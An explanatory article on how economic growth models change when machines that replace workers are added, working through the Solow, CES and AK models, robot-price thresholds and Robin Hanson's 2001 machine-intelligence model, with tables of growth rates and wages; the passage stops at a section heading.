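# How adding robots to economic growth models raises growth tenfold or more

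## The standard growth model before robots are added

An economic growth model is a set of equations that links what an economy produces to the machines, workers and technology it uses, and traces how production changes from year to year. Economists fitted the standard models to industrial countries, where output per person has grown at a roughly steady pace for about two centuries. With ordinary values, these models give growth of 2 to 4 percent a year. Some economists have since added robots to the same equations. A "robot" here is any produced machine, with its software, that can do a worker's job. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, reports that in a model the economist Robin Hanson built in 2001, growth is 4.3 percent a year before robots and 45 percent after. Growth is so much lower without robots mostly because of one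 assumption about labor in the original model.

### The Solow model

Robert Solow won the 1987 Nobel prize in economics for the original model. Earlier, Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had assumed that a unit of output takes a fixed amount of capital and a fixed number of workers. Capital here means produced things used in production, such as machines, buildings and computers. Under that assumption, a country with spare workers could double its growth rate just by doubling its saving. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After* (1987), Solow recalled that he had found this implausible. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), he dropped the fixed amounts and let producers vary the mix of capital and workers.

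The core of the model is a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of capital, labor and technology. The function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both workers and machines doubles output. Solow pointed out that this assumes there is no scarce resource like land. The function also has diminishing returns to capital, which means that if the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. For example, a bakery with four bakers gains a lot from a second oven but very little from a tenth.

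The usual formula with these properties is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^(1/3) × (B × L)^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and B is the level of technology, which here multiplies each worker's effectiveness. The exponents add up to one, so there are constant returns to scale. Capital's exponent is below one, so capital has diminishing returns, and doubling K alone raises output by only 26 percent.

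The exponents also determine how income is divided. In a competitive market, firms pay each input its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it adds. With this formula, capital receives one third of income and workers two thirds, however much there is of either. The workers' fraction is called the labor share. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier version of the review for readers outside economics, puts the historical capital share in developed countries at about one third.

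A capital share of one third looks low for the United States today. In *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labor share well under the two thirds this implies. The quarterly series in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, stood at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure and starts from a labor share of 60 percent. One third remains the textbook convention, and a higher capital share changes the size of the effects below but not their character.

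Two rules complete the model. People save a constant fraction s of output, and every saved dollar becomes new capital. A constant fraction d of existing capital wears out each year, which economists call depreciation. So:

yearly change in K = s × Y − d × K

Solow himself counted output after the replacement of worn-out capital, so his equations have no separate depreciation term. The logic is the same.

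### A worked example

In an economy with $300,000 of capital per worker and depreciation of 5 percent, $15,000 of capital per worker wears out each year. If output is $100,000 per worker and people save 15 percent of it, they replace exactly that amount. Capital and output per worker then stay the same from year to year, assuming for now that technology and the number of workers are constant.

Now let the saving rate double to 30 percent. In the first year people invest $30,000 per worker, $15,000 of which is replacement, so the capital stock grows by 5 percent. Output grows by about a third of that, or 1.7 percent. But the next $300,000 of capital is less productive than the first, while it wears out just as fast. Growth fades:

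| Years after saving doubles | Output per worker | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 1.7% |
| 10 | $113,300 | 0.9% |
| 20 | $121,900 | 0.6% |
| 50 | $134,600 | 0.2% |
| 100 | $140,200 | 0.03% |

Output per worker levels off at about $141,400, with $848,500 of capital per worker. At that point, saving is 30 percent of output, or $42,400 per worker, and all of it goes to replacing the 5 percent of the capital stock that wears out.

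When capital stops changing, s × Y equals d × K, so the ratio of capital to output is s/d. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives output per worker as B times the square root of that ratio. Doubling the saving rate therefore multiplies long-run income by the square root of two, a gain of 41 percent. With a capital share of 40 percent, the gain would be 59 percent. Even an economy that saved all its output would level off at about $258,000 per worker.

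The reason is that saving produces machines but not workers, so as machines accumulate, each has less labor to work with. Solow wrote in a footnote to the 1956 paper, "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor." Adding robots removes this assumption, which is "crucial" by Solow's own standard because the conclusions depend sensitively on it.

Long-run growth in the model must come from the other two inputs, labor and technology. Suppose the labor force grows by 1 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, roughly the rate Trammell and Korinek give for labor-augmenting technology since the Industrial Revolution in the 2025 revision of their review. Effective labor, B × L, then grows by 3 percent. In the long run, capital and output also grow by 3 percent, and output per worker grows by 2 percent. Keeping three dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output now takes a saving rate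 of 24 percent, because new capital must cover depreciation and also equip a growing effective workforce. A higher saving rate would again raise growth for a while, but growth would then return to 3 percent.

The historical record fits this fairly well. Solow found that US output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949, and attributed about seven-eighths of the increase to technical change, broadly defined, and one-eighth to additional capital. Edward Denison later credited capital with 12 percent of US business growth between 1929 and 1982. These calculations assume that market prices approximate marginal products, and Solow asked his audience to treat them as guides to orders of magnitude. They may also understate the contribution of investment, since much new technology arrives in new machines. Denison looked for this effect and concluded that it explained no additional growth,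 but a study of seven countries over the century to 1979 found that those that invested fastest also had the fastest technical progress.

### How easily machines replace workers

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily one input can replace another. To vary this, economists use a measure called the elasticity of substitution. If the cost of using a machine falls by 1 percent relative to the wage and firms respond by raising the number of machines per worker by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5. If they raise it by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2.

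At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Trammell and Korinek use the example of shoes, where a thousand extra left shoes are worthless without right ones. Below one, the inputs are gross complements, and an input that becomes plentiful loses income share because its price falls faster than its use rises. For example, people spent a larger part of their income on food when it was scarce. Above one, the inputs are gross substitutes and the plentiful input gains share, as factory goods did relative to handmade goods after the Industrial Revolution. At one, the price and quantity effects cancel, so the Cobb-Douglas shares stay constant. At an infinite elasticity, the inputs are perfect substitutes, which replace each other at a fixed rate however much of each is in use.

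A single formula covers all these cases. It is the CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With the number of workers and their technology held fixed, and capital's initial share at one third, it reads:

output multiple = [ (1/3) × x^r + 2/3 ]^(1/r)

Here x is capital as a multiple of its starting amount, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). A negative r gives gross complements, an r between zero and one gives gross substitutes, and r = 1 gives perfect substitutes, for which the formula becomes plain addition. As r approaches zero the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. Applied to the economy of the worked example, with $100,000 of output and $300,000 of capital per worker at the start, it gives:

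| Elasticity | Output per worker, 10 times the capital | Output per worker, 100 times the capital | Labor share, 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | $143,000 | $149,000 | over 99% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | $215,000 | $464,000 | 67% |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | $296,000 | $1,600,000 | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | $400,000 | $3,400,000 | 2% |

All four economies start out identical and stay close together for small changes in capital, but they diverge when capital becomes abundant. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed $150,000, however much capital is added, because workers are scarce. Under Cobb-Douglas, output has no upper limit, but every tenfold increase in capital only about doubles it. With perfect substitution, returns to capital don't diminish, so each further $300,000 of capital adds $33,300 a year to output. When the elasticity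 is above one, capital accumulation can sustain growth without better technology if people save enough, as Solow showed in 1956 with an elasticity of two.

Trammell and Korinek take the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be no higher than one at present. Constant-elasticity models hold this value fixed for convenience, but the true value may change as capital becomes more abundant or machines become more capable. An estimate from an economy with few robots is therefore weak evidence about the elasticity in an economy with many.

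### Higher output, faster growth and accelerating growth

People who argue that robots or AI will "raise growth" may mean quite different things. The mildest is a one-time rise in the level of output. Doubling the saving rate, for example, eventually raises income by 41 percent, and growth then returns to its old rate. In an example from Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not the rate at which that stock grows. Level effects are easy to mistake for lasting increases in growth because the economy does grow faster while output rises to its new level. They can also be very large. If output rose tenfold over twenty years and then went back to growing at 2 percent, growth would average 12 percent a year over those twenty years.

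A permanent rise in the growth rate moves the economy from one steady rate to a higher one, as the Industrial Revolution did when it raised world growth from near zero to above 2 percent. Even a small permanent rise eventually outweighs a large one-time gain in output. If one economy's growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, while another gains 41 percent immediately and keeps growing at 2 percent, the first overtakes the second after about 36 years.

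Growth accelerates when its percentage rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek call this a "Type I growth explosion" if the rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, or hyperbolic growth, the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. For instance, if growth starts at 3 percent a year and rises in proportion to output, output doubles after about 17 years, when growth is 6 percent. It has grown tenfold after 30 years, when growth is 30 percent, and the formula reaches infinity a little over three years later. Trammell and Korinek note that infinite output and eternal exponential growth are both physically impossible, so these formulas can describe an economy only until some limit, such as land or energy, constrains growth.

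### Annual and continuous growth rates

Growth of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times recent rates, goes by the name of explosive growth. At rates this high it matters how an author counts. An annual rate compares output at the end of a year with output at the start. Many growth models, Solow's included, run in continuous time and give the rate at an instant, like a bank account that adds interest at every moment. At 3 percent the two are nearly the same, and at 300 percent they are far apart:

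| Stated rate | Annual: output after one year | Annual: doubling time | Continuous: output after one year | Continuous: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 times | 23.4 years | 1.03 times | 23.1 years |
| 30% | 1.30 times | 2.6 years | 1.35 times | 2.3 years |
| 300% | 4 times | 6 months | 20 times | 12 weeks |

A continuous rate g equals an annual rate of e^g − 1, where e is about 2.718 and g is a decimal (0.30 for 30 percent). The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the continuous rate. Continuous rates are convenient because they add. In the Cobb-Douglas model, output growth is one third of capital growth plus two thirds of effective labor growth. If capital grew by 30 percent a year and effective labor by 3 percent, output would grow by 12 percent, but only for as long as saving could fund that pace of investment.

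## Adding a machine that can replace a worker

The smallest change that lets machines replace workers is to add together what the two produce:

Y = A × K + B × L

A is now the yearly output of one unit of capital, and B is the yearly output of one worker. Capital and labor are perfect substitutes in this formula. An economy with no workers still produces A × K, whereas under Cobb-Douglas it produces nothing.

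Capital consists of the same goods as output, so A also measures how fast capital can copy itself. If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of goods a year and all of them become new machines, the stock grows by half in a year, before wear. Trammell and Korinek describe A, the replication rate, as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Its value for real machines has to be measured.

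### Growth at a fixed replication rate

The rules for saving and depreciation stay the same:

yearly change in K = s × (A × K + B × L) − d × K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth of K = s × A − d + s × B × L / K

The last term is the investment that workers' output pays for. If capital keeps growing while the number of workers stays the same, this term shrinks toward zero. By then capital produces nearly everything, so output grows at the same rate as capital:

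long-run growth = s × A − d

Economists call this the AK model. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, an A of 0.5 gives growth of 7.5 percent a year, and an A of 1 gives 20 percent. Growth becomes explosive at an A of about 1.25. Growth can be this fast because the machines don't need workers to run them, so the thousandth adds as much as the first.

If A is fixed, growth settles at a steady rate, because s × A − d does not change as the economy expands. Growth is somewhat faster at the start. The economy in the worked example has $300,000 of capital per worker and a wage of $66,700. If its A suddenly became 0.5, capital would at first grow by 13 percent a year and output by 9 percent. Both rates would then gradually fall to 7.5 percent as saving from wages became less important. Growth accelerates only if A keeps rising, which requires better technology, not just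 more machines.

However, perfect substitution doesn't guarantee lasting growth. In the worked example's perfect-substitutes case, capital earns a third of output, or $33,300 on $300,000 of capital, so A is 0.11. At 25 percent saving, s × A is 2.8 percent, less than the 5 percent of capital that wears out, so output per worker levels off at $150,000. The economy would need an A above d/s, which is 0.20, to grow forever.

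The wage stays at B because an extra worker adds B to output however many machines there are. If capital grows without limit, the labor share falls toward zero even though wages don't fall.

### When robots become worth building

In Y = AK + BL, every piece of capital competes with workers. Most actual capital helps them instead: an oven makes a baker more productive, and only a mechanical baker replaces one. Trammell and Korinek therefore divide capital into equipment and robots. With E for equipment, R for the number of robots and one third for equipment's exponent, their formula becomes:

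Y = E^(1/3) × [B × (L + R)]^(2/3)

A robot does exactly the work of one person, and both need equipment. Each robot costs p, so total capital is E + p × R, where E is equipment and R is the number of robots. The price is per worker replaced, so a $90,000 machine that does the work of three people counts as three robots at $30,000 each.

Investors put their money where it earns more. In the worked example, $300,000 of equipment earns $33,300 a year, a return of 11.1 percent before depreciation. A robot earns the wage of the worker it replaces, $66,700 a year, so its return is also 11.1 percent if it costs $600,000. Robots are therefore worth building only if they cost less than $600,000.

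The general rule follows in the same way. Before there are any robots, a dollar of equipment earns (1/3) × Y/K, and a dollar spent on robots would earn (2/3) × (Y/L)/p. The second is larger when

K/L > p/2

If the capital share is a instead of one third, robots become worth building once capital per worker reaches p × a/(1 − a), where p is the price of a robot. This threshold applies if robots wear out as fast as equipment and cost nothing extra to run.

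An economy can reach this threshold without any progress in robotics. Under ordinary growth, capital and output rise together, so equipment keeps earning 11.1 percent. Wages rise with technology, by 2 percent a year in the earlier example. A robot that costs $1.2 million would earn 5.6 percent today, so nobody would build it. If its price stayed the same, rising wages would bring its return up to that of equipment in 35 years. A robot that costs $6 million would take 115 years, or much less if robot prices fell the way computer prices have.

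Trammell and Korinek trace the idea that high wages encourage automation back to at least Habakkuk (1962). They credit Hanson (2001) and Sasaki (2023) with observing that it applies equally to machines that could do all work. From this they conclude that if such machines are possible at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, so a period of rapid growth and falling labor share is likely at some point.

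This conclusion depends on robots staying the same price while wages rise. If making a robot always took the same number of hours of human work, its price would rise with wages, and the economy would never get closer to the threshold. So it matters a great deal whether machines can take over making robots.

### How cheap robots have to be

Once robots are worth building, investors divide their money between robots and equipment so that both earn the same return. In this economy, that means every worker, human or robot, has equipment worth half the price of a robot, or p/2. A $30,000 robot therefore needs $15,000 of equipment, and together they produce $36,800 a year by the same Cobb-Douglas formula as before. Dividing $36,800 by the total cost of $45,000 gives an A of 0.82. The next robot and its equipment cost the same and produce the same amount, so returns to capital no longer diminish,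 and the formula is again Y = AK + BL.

The table below repeats this calculation for other prices, keeping the worked example's 25 percent saving rate, 5 percent depreciation and constant technology. None of the figures come from the papers. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Cost of a robot | Equipment per worker or robot | Replication rate (A) | Long-run growth | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
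| $600,000 | $300,000 | 0.11 | −2.2% | $66,700 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.37 | 4.2% | $36,700 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | 0.82 | 15.5% | $24,600 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | 1.70 | 37.6% | $17,000 |

All four robots are perfect substitutes for a worker. Their price determines whether the economy stops growing or grows by more than a third each year.

The negative rate in the top row means that capital would shrink without workers' saving, not that the economy shrinks. When a robot costs $600,000, output levels off at $150,000 per worker, a one-time gain of 16 percent over the $129,000 it would reach without robots.

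Growth continues forever only if robots cost less than about $248,000. They must cost less than about $123,000 for growth to exceed the 3 percent that came from technology and a growing labor force in the earlier example. Explosive growth requires a price of about $16,000, less than a quarter of the original yearly wage. Halving the price of robots raises A by 59 percent rather than doubling it, because each robot then works with less equipment and produces less.

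Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, also found that growth can continue forever without technological progress once automation enters a standard model. His model has traditional capital, which replaces workers imperfectly, and automation capital, which replaces them perfectly. He found as well that long-run growth declines with population growth. In the Solow model, faster population growth lowers the level of income per person but leaves its long-run growth rate alone. With robots, total output grows at s × A − d regardless of how many people there are, so income per person grows at

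s × A − d − n

where n is population growth. With $100,000 robots and a constant population, income per person grows by 4.2 percent a year in the long run. If population grows by 1 percent a year, that falls to 3.2 percent. Extra people add almost nothing to output when machines do nearly all the work, but they still share the income.

Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that a flaw in Prettner's analysis invalidates his main results. They argued that both types of capital are equally good ways to store wealth, so both must earn the same return. The objection is fair, since nobody would keep buying the type that earns less. But the calculations in the table above already use equal returns, and they still produce endless growth and the population effect when robots are cheap enough. Heer and Irmen also showed that the model greatly overestimates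 the fall in the US labor share over the previous fifty years, which suggests that most automation in those decades did not perfectly replace workers.

### Why the wage falls in the table

The wage in the last column falls as robots get cheaper because robots compete with equipment for investment. Y = AK + BL on its own would leave the wage unchanged. With robots at $30,000, investors would sell off or convert equipment until each worker had $15,000 of it instead of $300,000. Output per human worker would jump from $100,000 to $270,000, with more than six robots for every person. The wage would drop by 63 percent, and the labor share from 67 to 9 percent.

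*Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines* (Hoon, 2019) finds the same pattern in a model where households choose how much to save. When robots that do the same work as people become profitable, the wage falls immediately, and the interest rate jumps and stays high. The wage never recovers, no matter how much capital accumulates, because investors split the additional capital between robots and equipment, so equipment per worker never rises.

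The immediate drop in the wage depends on Hoon's assumption that firms can turn conventional machines into robots overnight. Real factories can't do this. If firms could only add robots through new investment, the wage would fall more slowly. Hoon also notes that robots encourage investment in buildings and other slow-to-install capital that complements both human and robot labor. This investment pulls wages up.

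Better technology can also raise wages. In the model with equipment and robots, Trammell and Korinek show that wages rise if general productivity grows fast enough relative to the productivity of robots per dollar. With a capital share of one third, general productivity has to grow at least a third as fast. So if the price of robots halves, general productivity must rise by 26 percent to keep wages from falling.

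Humanoid robots have been compared to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once there is enough capital to equip the larger workforce. If their skills are different, total wages of the existing population rise, although wages fall in some occupations. The comparison leaves out that robots, unlike immigrants, are bought with savings that could otherwise buy equipment, which is why wages in the table don't recover.

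Hoon contrasts these robots with ones that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, such as a device that lets an older worker lift heavy loads. The formula for labor is then (1 + R) × L instead of L + R, which changes the effect on wages. Wages may rise or fall when such robots first appear, but after that they keep growing, even without further technological progress.

### When machines replace workers imperfectly

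If machines are instead gross but imperfect substitutes for workers, r in the CES formula lies between zero and one. Once capital has grown to a very large multiple x of its starting amount, the labor term hardly matters, and output is close to (1/3)^(1/r) × x times its own starting amount. Each extra unit of capital still adds less than the one before, but never less than a minimum, A. As before, endless growth requires s × A to exceed d, or d + n if income per person is to keep growing.

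If the elasticity is one or less, the minimum return on capital is zero, and capital alone can't sustain growth. Peretto and Seater (2007), in *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change*, attribute the difference to whether labor is essential, meaning that output would be zero without it. If an essential input can't be produced, the return on capital eventually falls to zero. When the elasticity is above one, labor isn't essential, so the return on capital can stay positive.

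A positive minimum may still be too low to sustain growth. In the worked example with an elasticity of two, the minimum is 3.7 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. That is less than the 5 cents that wear out, so the economy would stop growing even if people saved everything they produced. The minimum is 8.4 cents with an elasticity of five and 11.1 cents with perfect substitutes, both below the 20 cents the economy needs to keep growing at a saving rate of 25 percent. In the earlier table, an economy with an elasticity of two and a hundred times the capital produces $1.6 million per worker, but maintaining that much capital would take 94 percent of output.

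The example of endless growth in Solow's 1956 paper, with its elasticity of two, rests on the formula

Y = (a × √K + √L)²

in which a measures how productive capital is. As capital accumulates, output approaches a² × K. Since Solow's output is net of depreciation, capital only has to outpace the labor force, and output per person grows forever if

s × a² > n

If a is 0.2 and the labor force grows by 1 percent a year, the saving rate has to exceed 25 percent for income per person to grow forever. At a saving rate of 16 percent, income per person levels off at 25 times what a worker could produce without capital, and workers receive 20 percent of it. At a saving rate of 36 percent, income per person grows forever, but in the long run by only 0.44 percent a year.

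de La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, extended the condition to any elasticity. For each saving rate there is a minimum elasticity above which income per person grows forever. This minimum is lower when people save more or when capital has a larger weight in production, and higher when the labor force grows faster. Technological progress that makes workers more productive sets a higher bar. Income per person then grows at the rate of technological progress anyway, and substitution only raises its long-run growth if capital can grow faster than technology and the labor force combined.

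Steigum (2011) applied this reasoning to robots in *Robotics and Growth*, using a model where the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is high and people choose how much to save. The economy either settles into a steady state or keeps growing, depending on technology and people's preferences. If it keeps growing, a subsidy for saving raises the growth rate permanently. This is another way robots change the Solow model, where more saving normally raises growth only for a while. If robots cost $30,000 each, for instance, raising the saving rate from 25 to 30 percent would permanently add four percentage points to growth.

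Peretto and Seater criticize theories of this type for making growth depend on whether the elasticity happens to be high enough, which research can't change. In their own model, firms pay for research that raises the exponent on capital in a Cobb-Douglas formula. If people save enough, the exponent approaches one and the economy ends up in the AK model. Otherwise research stops early and the economy behaves as in Solow's model. This seems more realistic for robots, since firms have to pay to develop the ability to replace workers.

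Wages do much better when machines are imperfect rather than perfect substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek show that wages then rise with output even if workers' own technology stands still, because abundant capital still complements labor slightly. With a constant number of workers, wages rise in proportion to output raised to the power of one over the elasticity of substitution. If output grows a hundredfold, wages grow tenfold when the elasticity is two, but only by 58 percent when it is ten. The labor share falls toward zero in both cases. Over long periods, whether substitution is perfect or almost perfect therefore has little effect on growth but a large effect on wages.

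### Machines that only need to make machines

In the models so far, machines replace workers in producing everything. But the growth of capital depends only on how the economy makes capital goods. If machines can make more machines without people, the capital stock can keep growing even while people still cut hair and wait tables.

In a simple version by Trammell and Korinek, machines alone produce new machines, so capital grows at s × A − d, where s is now the fraction of capital used to make machines. People use the rest of the capital to make consumer goods, according to a Cobb-Douglas formula. Consumption grows at the growth rate of capital times capital's exponent in that formula. With an A of 0.82, an s of 25 percent and an exponent of one third, capital grows by 15.5 percent a year and consumption by 5.2 percent. Workers keep two thirds of the income from consumer goods, and their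 wages also grow by 5.2 percent.

This combination of fast growth and a stable labor share requires an elasticity of exactly one in consumer goods. If the elasticity is lower, workers become the bottleneck, and consumption can grow only as fast as their technology improves. If it is higher, the labor share falls. Trammell and Korinek consider the combination a technical possibility and set it aside for the rest of their review.

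Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, developed a much more general version, with many consumer goods and separate sectors for machines, robots and education. Each sector combines machines with tasks, and either people or robots can do each task. Technology never improves in the model. Growth can continue forever only if robots can help make robots at a cost that stays limited, which they call self-replication, and some households are patient enough to keep saving.

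In one example, robots can make more robots only if each can do more than half a unit of work. Machines and tasks are gross complements in the robot sector, with an elasticity of 0.5, so making a robot takes at least half a unit of human work however many machines there are. A robot that can do only half a unit or less can't replace the work that went into making it. Robots then never become profitable, long-run growth is zero and the labor share stays at 50 percent. If a robot can do more than half a unit, its price has an upper limit relative to the cost of renting machines, so wages will pass that price if the economy keeps growing.

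This addresses the worry that robot prices would rise along with wages. It also shows that an elasticity above one between machines and labor isn't always necessary. In the robot sector, self-replication always holds if the elasticity is one or more, and if machines and tasks are gross complements, it only requires robots that are productive enough. But robots must be able to do the tasks, so the result depends on Ray and Mookherjee's assumption that machines can already do every task at some price. Under this assumption, a burger restaurant employs people because their wages are low enough, not because automating it is impossible.

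Their result is also about whether growth ends, not how fast the economy grows. The growth rate depends on saving and on how much capital it takes to make more capital, as in the robot-price table.

Under these conditions, every sector that keeps growing eventually becomes almost fully automated. The labor share falls to zero unless people spend an ever larger part of their growing income on things humans make. Workers can move to occupations that robots haven't reached, but this only slows the decline.

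Wages may still grow without limit if there are always occupations where a few people add a great deal to the work of many robots, and if the cost of retraining for those occupations stays limited. Wages have a ceiling if robots are good enough at every job that an additional person adds only a limited amount more than an additional robot.

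## Hanson's 2001 model and where its tenfold rise comes from

Most of the growth in Robin Hanson's model comes from the falling price of computers. In the robot models above, a machine costs the same every year, but the price of computer hardware fell quickly for decades. If the machines that replace workers are mostly computers, adding a machine worker becomes cheaper every year.

Hanson was at first skeptical that any single technology could bring very fast growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), he argued that production needs land, energy, specialized workers, regulatory approval and much else, so making one of these much cheaper helps only a little before the others become bottlenecks. Such a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment, and he asked anyone who believed in one to explain why in standard economic terms. That September, he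 proposed a candidate himself in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), a post announcing a model in which machines do the work of people, who take part in nearly all production. The equations below come from the later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001).

### The equations

The production function is again Cobb-Douglas, with computers separate from other capital:

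Y = T × L^0.25 × K^0.50 × M^0.02

T is the general level of technology, L is labor and M is ordinary computers, which help workers. K is all other capital, including education and training. Labor's exponent is only 0.25, compared with two thirds in the worked example, because much of what people earn counts here as a return on their education.

The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent, as if some other input, such as land, were fixed. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative. Growth models often assume constant or increasing returns, which would make growth faster.

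Labor is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U, who are perfect substitutes:

L = H + U

People either consume output or turn it into capital:

Y = consumption + yearly change in K + p × (yearly change in M + yearly change in U)

Here p is the price of computers. Ordinary computers and machine workers have the same price, which falls at a constant rate c whatever happens in the rest of the economy. The model assumes that capital doesn't wear out and that new machines start work immediately. Adding a constant rate of depreciation or a fixed construction delay would lower the level of output but not its steady growth rate.

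### What investors require from a machine that loses value

An investor who buys a computer has to earn interest on the purchase and also make up for the fall in its price. At an interest rate of I, a computer must therefore earn

(I + c) × p

a year. At 5 percent interest, a $100,000 machine with a stable price has to earn $5,000 a year. If its price halves every two years, it has to earn about $39,700, since the investor could have bought it for much less by waiting.

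The same condition applies to machine workers. As with the robots in the previous section, rising wages eventually make them profitable, and here falling prices make this happen sooner. Machine intelligence comes into use when its price makes it worth buying, and the model does not specify a date for its invention.

### Growth before and after machine workers

The growth formula follows from how fast each input has to grow. Output grows at rate g, general technology at t and the population at n. Other capital earns 0.5 × Y/K, which has to equal a constant interest rate, so K grows as fast as output. Computers earn 0.02 × Y/M, which has to fall as fast as their price, at rate c, so M grows at g + c.

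Before there are machine workers, labor grows only with the population:

g = t + 0.25 × n + 0.50 × g + 0.02 × (g + c)

Collecting the terms with g gives

g = (t + 0.25 × n + 0.02 × c) / (1 − 0.52)

After machines take over, human workers are a negligible part of labor. Investors buy machine workers on the same terms as other computers, so labor also grows at g + c, and the formula becomes

g = (t + 0.27 × c) / (1 − 0.77)

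Hanson assumed that general technology improves by 1 percent a year and the population grows by 1.5 percent. He also assumed that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c 34.7 percent. Before machine workers, growth is 2.07 divided by 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year, and output doubles every 16 years. With machine workers, growth is 10.36 divided by 0.23, or 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. These are continuous rates, so at 45 percent, output rises by 57 percent in a year.

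The tenfold rise is the product of two changes. The top of the fraction, which measures direct improvement, becomes five times as large because falling computer prices now apply to an exponent of 0.27 instead of 0.02. The bottom falls by half because investment can now increase labor too. With these changes, halving the price of computers eventually raises output by 126 percent, compared with 3 percent before.

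Growth therefore depends on how fast the price of machine workers falls, not on how low it is. In the previous section's robot-price table, by contrast, cheaper robots meant permanently faster growth even if their price never changed again. Hanson's model differs because it has diminishing returns, so a single price cut raises the level of output, but growth stays at 45 percent only while the price keeps falling. If prices halved every two years for 20 years and then stopped falling, output would grow about 8,000-fold in those 20 years, but growth would then drop back to 4.3 percent.

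His formula also has no saving rate. He assumes that investors supply capital until returns fall to the interest rate they demand. In his June 1998 essay, that rate is a standard discount rate of 3 percent plus one point for each point of growth in consumption. With those values, the interest rate would be 48 percent. Counting education spending as investment, people would have to invest about 73 percent of output, compared with 31 percent before machine workers.

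Wages do worse here than in the robot models with constant prices. A human worker can earn only as much as a machine worker, (I + c) × p, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, faster than output, so output per worker keeps falling. Hanson compares this to Malthus's theory of population, in which people multiply until their incomes fall to subsistence. Human incomes can still grow rapidly if people own a constant fraction of the capital.

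### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table applies Hanson's formulas to other values. Only the first row comes from his paper.

| Change to Hanson's assumptions | Growth before machine workers | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time with machine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Constant computer prices | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Computer prices fall 10% a year | 3.3% | 16% | 4.3 years |
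| No progress in general technology | 2.2% | 41% | 20 months |
| Constant population | 3.5% | 45% | 18 months |
| Exponent of other capital 0.40 | 3.6% | 31% | 2.2 years |
| Exponent of other capital 0.60 | 5.4% | 80% | 10 months |
| Exponent of labor 0.35 | 4.6% | 106% | 8 months |
| Only half of each machine worker gets cheaper | 4.3% | 26% | 2.6 years |

If computer prices stay constant, replacing all human workers raises growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent, and 4.3 percent is also the growth rate of Hanson's economy without machine workers. Falling prices therefore account for about nine tenths of the 45 percent. Explosive growth requires prices to halve at least every three years or so. General technology and population growth hardly affect the growth rate once machines do the work.

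The last row concerns what a machine worker consists of. Hanson assumes its price falls as fast as that of computer hardware, but it may also need software, training, or a body with motors and hands. In a more detailed version of the model, he separates hardware from software, whose price doesn't fall especially fast. The growth formula keeps the same form, and he concludes that his results are robust to the distinction. But growth drops from 45 percent to 26 if hardware and parts with a constant price are equally important in a machine worker.

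### From tenfold to a hundredfold

Dividing by 0.23 is the same as multiplying by 4.3. The multiplier is

1 / (1 − combined exponents of the inputs that investment can increase)

An improvement that directly raises output by 1 percent also pays for 1 percent more capital, computers and machine workers. These inputs raise output by another 0.77 percent, which pays for more inputs, and so on. The total rise in output is 1 + 0.77 + 0.77² + ..., or 4.3 percent. Without machine workers, each round adds only 0.52 times as much as the one before, and the total is 2.1 percent.

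If the combined exponents are close to one, the rounds hardly shrink and the total becomes very large. Hanson tried raising all of his exponents by 20 percent, which brings their sum to 0.924, and lowered general technological progress so that growth before machine workers stayed the same. The economy with machine workers then doubles in less than six months. Repeating his calculation for other sums gives:

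| Combined exponents | Multiplier | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 4.3 | 45% | 18 months |
| 0.90 | 10 | 114% | 7 months |
| 0.924 | 13 | 152% | 5.5 months |
| 0.95 | 20 | 235% | 3.5 months |
| 0.97 | 33 | 398% | 2 months |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,209% | 3 weeks |

Growth before machine workers is 4.3 percent in every row, so a hundredfold increase requires combined exponents of about 0.972. Economists who agree about what machines can do may therefore expect growth to rise either tenfold or a hundredfold, depending only on how much of production they think relies on things that investment can't increase. The difference between 0.77 and 0.972 is hard to measure while human labor is still one of those things.

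When the exponents add up to exactly one, the formula has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating while computer prices fall. The exponents in the previous section's robot economy also added up to one, but growth was steady there because robot prices were constant and people saved a fixed fraction of output.

### Jobs that people keep

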